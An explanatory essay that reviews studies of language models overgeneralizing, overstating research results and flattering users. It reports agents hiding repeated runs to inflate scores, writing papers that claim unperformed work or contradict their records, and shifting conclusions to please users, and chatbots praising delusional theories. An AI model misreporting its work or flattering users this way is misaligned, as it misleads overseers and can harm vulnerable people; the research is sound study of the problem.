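In one clinical trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at either of two weekly doses. The conclusion of a summary generated by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

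*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole group without saying how many of its members it meant, used the present tense, or recommended an action. By this standard, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts.

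For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the models with those that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. This is a large difference, but smaller than a fivefold difference in probability. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have.

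Telling models in the prompt not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The table uses the researchers' counts for 100 medical abstracts, of which 80 had limited conclusions and 20 had broad ones.

| Model | Limited conclusions broadened: plain request, accuracy request | Broad conclusions narrowed: plain request, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89%, 91% | 10%, 0% |
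| ChatGPT-4o | 60%, 76% | 15%, 5% |
| DeepSeek | 36%, 84% | 15%, 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18%, 10% | 15%, 20% |

We would expect a merely careless model to narrow broad conclusions about as often as it broadened limited ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that, but the other three models mostly broadened them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that warning a model against inaccuracy may backfire, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, though nobody has tested this. A simpler possibility is that the warning produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a broad phrase, and one such phrase was enough for a summary to count as overgeneralized.

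The measure also counts some harmless changes as overgeneralizations. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. Many readers would take these to mean the same thing, but the researchers judged only whether a statement went beyond the original, not whether it was true. Random word choice also contributed to overgeneralization. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

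A model could make these errors without preferring theories that connect many facts. A summary that extends a trial's result from its participants to all young people with diabetes covers more people, but it doesn't help anyone predict one fact from another. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters favour confident, widely applicable answers. That would explain why most of the errors are in the same direction, but developers also used ratings to train the Claude models, and those models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this study, but the newest it tested date from early 2025, and the differences between developers are too large to extend the trend to the models of late 2026.

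### Write-ups that claim too much

A model that does its own research can overstate its results in more ways, because it also decides which experiments to run and which to mention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for training language models. The researchers then compared the results with a method that humans had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for the extra time it took. Fable 5's method did not help.

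Both write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores across runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its own repeats.

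Both models had noted while working that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, so careless wording can't explain the inflated claims. A taste for grand theories doesn't explain them either, because they concerned one training method and its test results. The models had a target and were failing to beat it. Owen and Bye leave open how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

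A larger test found similar problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done, described methods that did not match its code, or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

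A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 failures were not necessarily all frauds. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its own papers. Still, the agents' instructions described what the check would cover, including the requirement that every number trace back to a record. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures partly to lenient self-checking and to agents that reduced the scope of their task without saying so. An agent that narrows its experiment but not its conclusion will overgeneralize even if it has no bias toward broad conclusions.

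The clearest evidence that language models adjust their conclusions to please the user comes from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). Two agents analysed the same research question many times, as teams of human analysts had done. When the instructions told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, one agent declared support in 90% of its analyses, up from 10%. Its numerical estimates stayed essentially the same, so it had changed its interpretation of them to suit the request. A milder prompt, which only told the agents a researcher's prior opinion, changed their choice of methods but not their estimates or conclusions.

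Prompts can also influence the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reported that subtle framing could nudge agents into searching for an analysis that confirmed the hypothesis.

### A sweeping claim that something is impossible

Not every agent exaggerates its success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve the story. Both agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and the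 main agent caught the error each time.

One of the two agents overgeneralized in the opposite direction. It was asked to design a way to detect when a certain kind of model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial data. With 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper and had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general statement by giving an example.

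That argument is weak. Suppose that one in ten plausible approaches works, and that the agent's small tests would detect a working approach only half the time. The probability that six approaches would all fail the tests is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

A sweeping negative result can look like one simple explanation for six failures, but the agent also had few alternatives, because its instructions required a paper and did not let it report that it had nothing to publish. The researchers had asked for a detector, so the claim can't have been an attempt to flatter them. When a separate copy of the model reviewed the draft, it made nearly the same criticism as Nguyen, that the failures of six hand-designed measures did not establish the general claim. The agent could therefore produce the right objection as a reviewer, yet it responded to such reviews of its own work mainly by adding caveats.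 Kirgis and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failings. However, two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

### When the supplied theory is wrong

An agent that uses a theory where it doesn't apply should notice its predictions failing and look for the reason. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents working on tasks such as identifying molecules and working out hidden circuits. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered some evidence and then didn't use it. Agents revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of runs.

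The second figure is less serious than it sounds, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. The models were also old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the steps in the runs. The first figure is harder to explain away. One possible cause is that agents lose track of what they currently believe. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents that kept a written set of competing causal models and revised them after each experiment gave more accurate explanations and predictions than ordinary agents in all three fields tested.

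*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests newer models on a problem whose right answer is known exactly. An agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent sees the results of one heating experiment, designs up to four more, and fits a simulator to the data. For each property, it reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

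In some tasks the simulator leaves out real physics, for example by treating the plate as a single piece when it is two pieces glued together. In one such case, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect on a graph but gave a conductivity 12% too low. The only clue was a pattern in the small remaining errors. An agent that trusts the simulator here is applying a general theory to a case it does not fit, as astronomers did when they applied Newton's law to Mercury.

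Most models overstated what their evidence showed. At default settings, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5's 49%, and those of the three open models between 20% and 38%. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained it 94% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2's 99%. Neither did so by giving wide ranges. Astra's were no wider than Opus's, and its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. Astra and Fable often designed experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the missing physics hardly mattered. This let Astra get good answers even in many cases where it never identified the flaw.

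Opus named the flaw in 35% of these runs, but even then its ranges missed the true value almost a quarter of the time. Asking models for wider ranges did not solve the problem. More reasoning helped Opus, improving its score more than tenfold at the highest settings. This suggests that it could correct the mistake but usually stopped too early. Older and open models gained nothing from extra reasoning.

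An agent could predict accurately and still hold a wrong theory. Each agent also had to predict a measurement it was not allowed to make, with the heater running harder and longer than in any permitted experiment. Every time the simulator was missing physics, the measurement fell within the range that Astra and the current Claude models gave, even when Opus had the plate's properties wrong. An error in one property can compensate for an error in the theory, so accurate predictions don't necessarily lead the agent to the correct theory.

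Of these results, this one comes closest to the overgeneralization that the first view predicts. No user had an opinion to flatter, and the numbers were wrong however the agents worded them. But the researchers had given the agents the simulator, so the agents did not choose it for its breadth. When several simulators were available, the current models nearly always picked the right one if it was among them.

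### Chatbots and grand theories

In conversation, the broad theory usually comes from the user. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* reported on a recruiter near Toronto who had asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. Over the next three weeks, he and the chatbot developed what it called a revolutionary kind of mathematics, with uses from codebreaking to levitation. He asked it more than fifty times whether this was real, and it reassured him. He lost confidence in the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance it was true.

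For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Nine users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. Another user's conversations covered new discoveries in mathematics and physics as well as drugs and misdiagnosed illness, and led to an attempt to found a church.

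In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas were very important. They often did this by restating a user's remark in grander terms and then extending it. When one user wondered whether an AI that cannot feel stillness could be sentient, the chatbot called the thought "a huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Conversations tended to go on longer after a chatbot told the user their ideas were important, but this may only be because excited users were more likely both to receive such messages and to keep talking.

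We can't estimate from these logs how common such conversations are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. About four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model. Another 12% were with GPT-5, which also flattered users and encouraged delusions, but there was too little data to compare the two. A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' moderately well.

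The chatbots in these logs praised almost anything, so their praise for a theory of everything is better evidence of flattery than of a preference for unified explanations. One told a user that an idea about software design could become "multibillion-dollar IP", and chatbots told nearly all the users that they, the chatbots, had feelings.

An experimenter could distinguish flattery from a bias towards broad theories by offering a model one shared cause or several separate ones, as in the puzzle about the alien's diseases, and varying which explanation the user claimed to have thought of. A model that only flatters would favour the user's explanation. A model biased only towards broad theories would favour the shared cause in both cases, and a model with both faults would praise the shared cause most when the user claimed it.

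Even if language models have no bias towards broad theories, their flattery could increase people's belief in grand theories more than in modest ones. Somebody who wrongly believes their kettle is broken will find out when they next make tea, whatever a chatbot tells them. But a new theory of physics may never get such a test, so the chatbot's opinion has more influence on whether they believe it.

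### How ratings reward agreement

Training a model on people's approval can teach it to agree with them even if nobody intends it to. Suppose nine out of ten theories users propose are wrong, and users approve of 70% of answers that endorse their theory but only 40% of answers that criticise it. A model that always endorses the theory will win approval 70% of the time, while a model that endorses only the correct theories and criticises the rest will win approval 43% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4). Training on these ratings will favour the first model, although it is wrong about nine theories in ten.

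*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with a person's views was one of the best predictors of which of two answers people would prefer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited it.

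Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, but *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word has no consistent definition. It can mean agreeing with a false claim, praising someone too much or holding back criticism, so two measurements of sycophancy may not be comparable. Moore and colleagues found it in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but they counted as sycophantic messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good listener might also do.

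Anthropic used a narrower standard to measure sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance from its model, Claude. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and few of these conversations can have concerned physics. But spiritual beliefs, like grand theories, are hard to test and important to the people who hold them, so the rate of sycophancy may be higher than 9% in conversations about grand theories.

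### Conversations that weaken a theory

Models can also weaken people's belief in theories that explain too much. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

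The conversations seem to have reduced belief mostly through facts. In a later experiment by the same group, the conversations stopped reducing belief when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Even if conspiracy believers distrust official sources, many of them will evidently respond to contrary evidence if it addresses the particular facts that impressed them, such as an odd detail that the official account left out.

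The researchers in these experiments told the model to argue against the conspiracy theory, so the results show that a model can criticise such a theory well, but not that it will do so unprompted. Gemini's verdict on the recruiter's mathematics better shows how a model responds when somebody simply asks, but it is only one case, and Gemini had not spent three weeks helping to develop the theory. A user who wants an honest opinion may do better to start a new conversation, preferably with a different model, and present the theory as someone else's.

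In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, which suggests that the instructions mattered far more than any bias the model had toward the broader explanation. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. But participants rated the model higher when it had argued for the conspiracy, so training it on those ratings would teach it to promote conspiracy theories.
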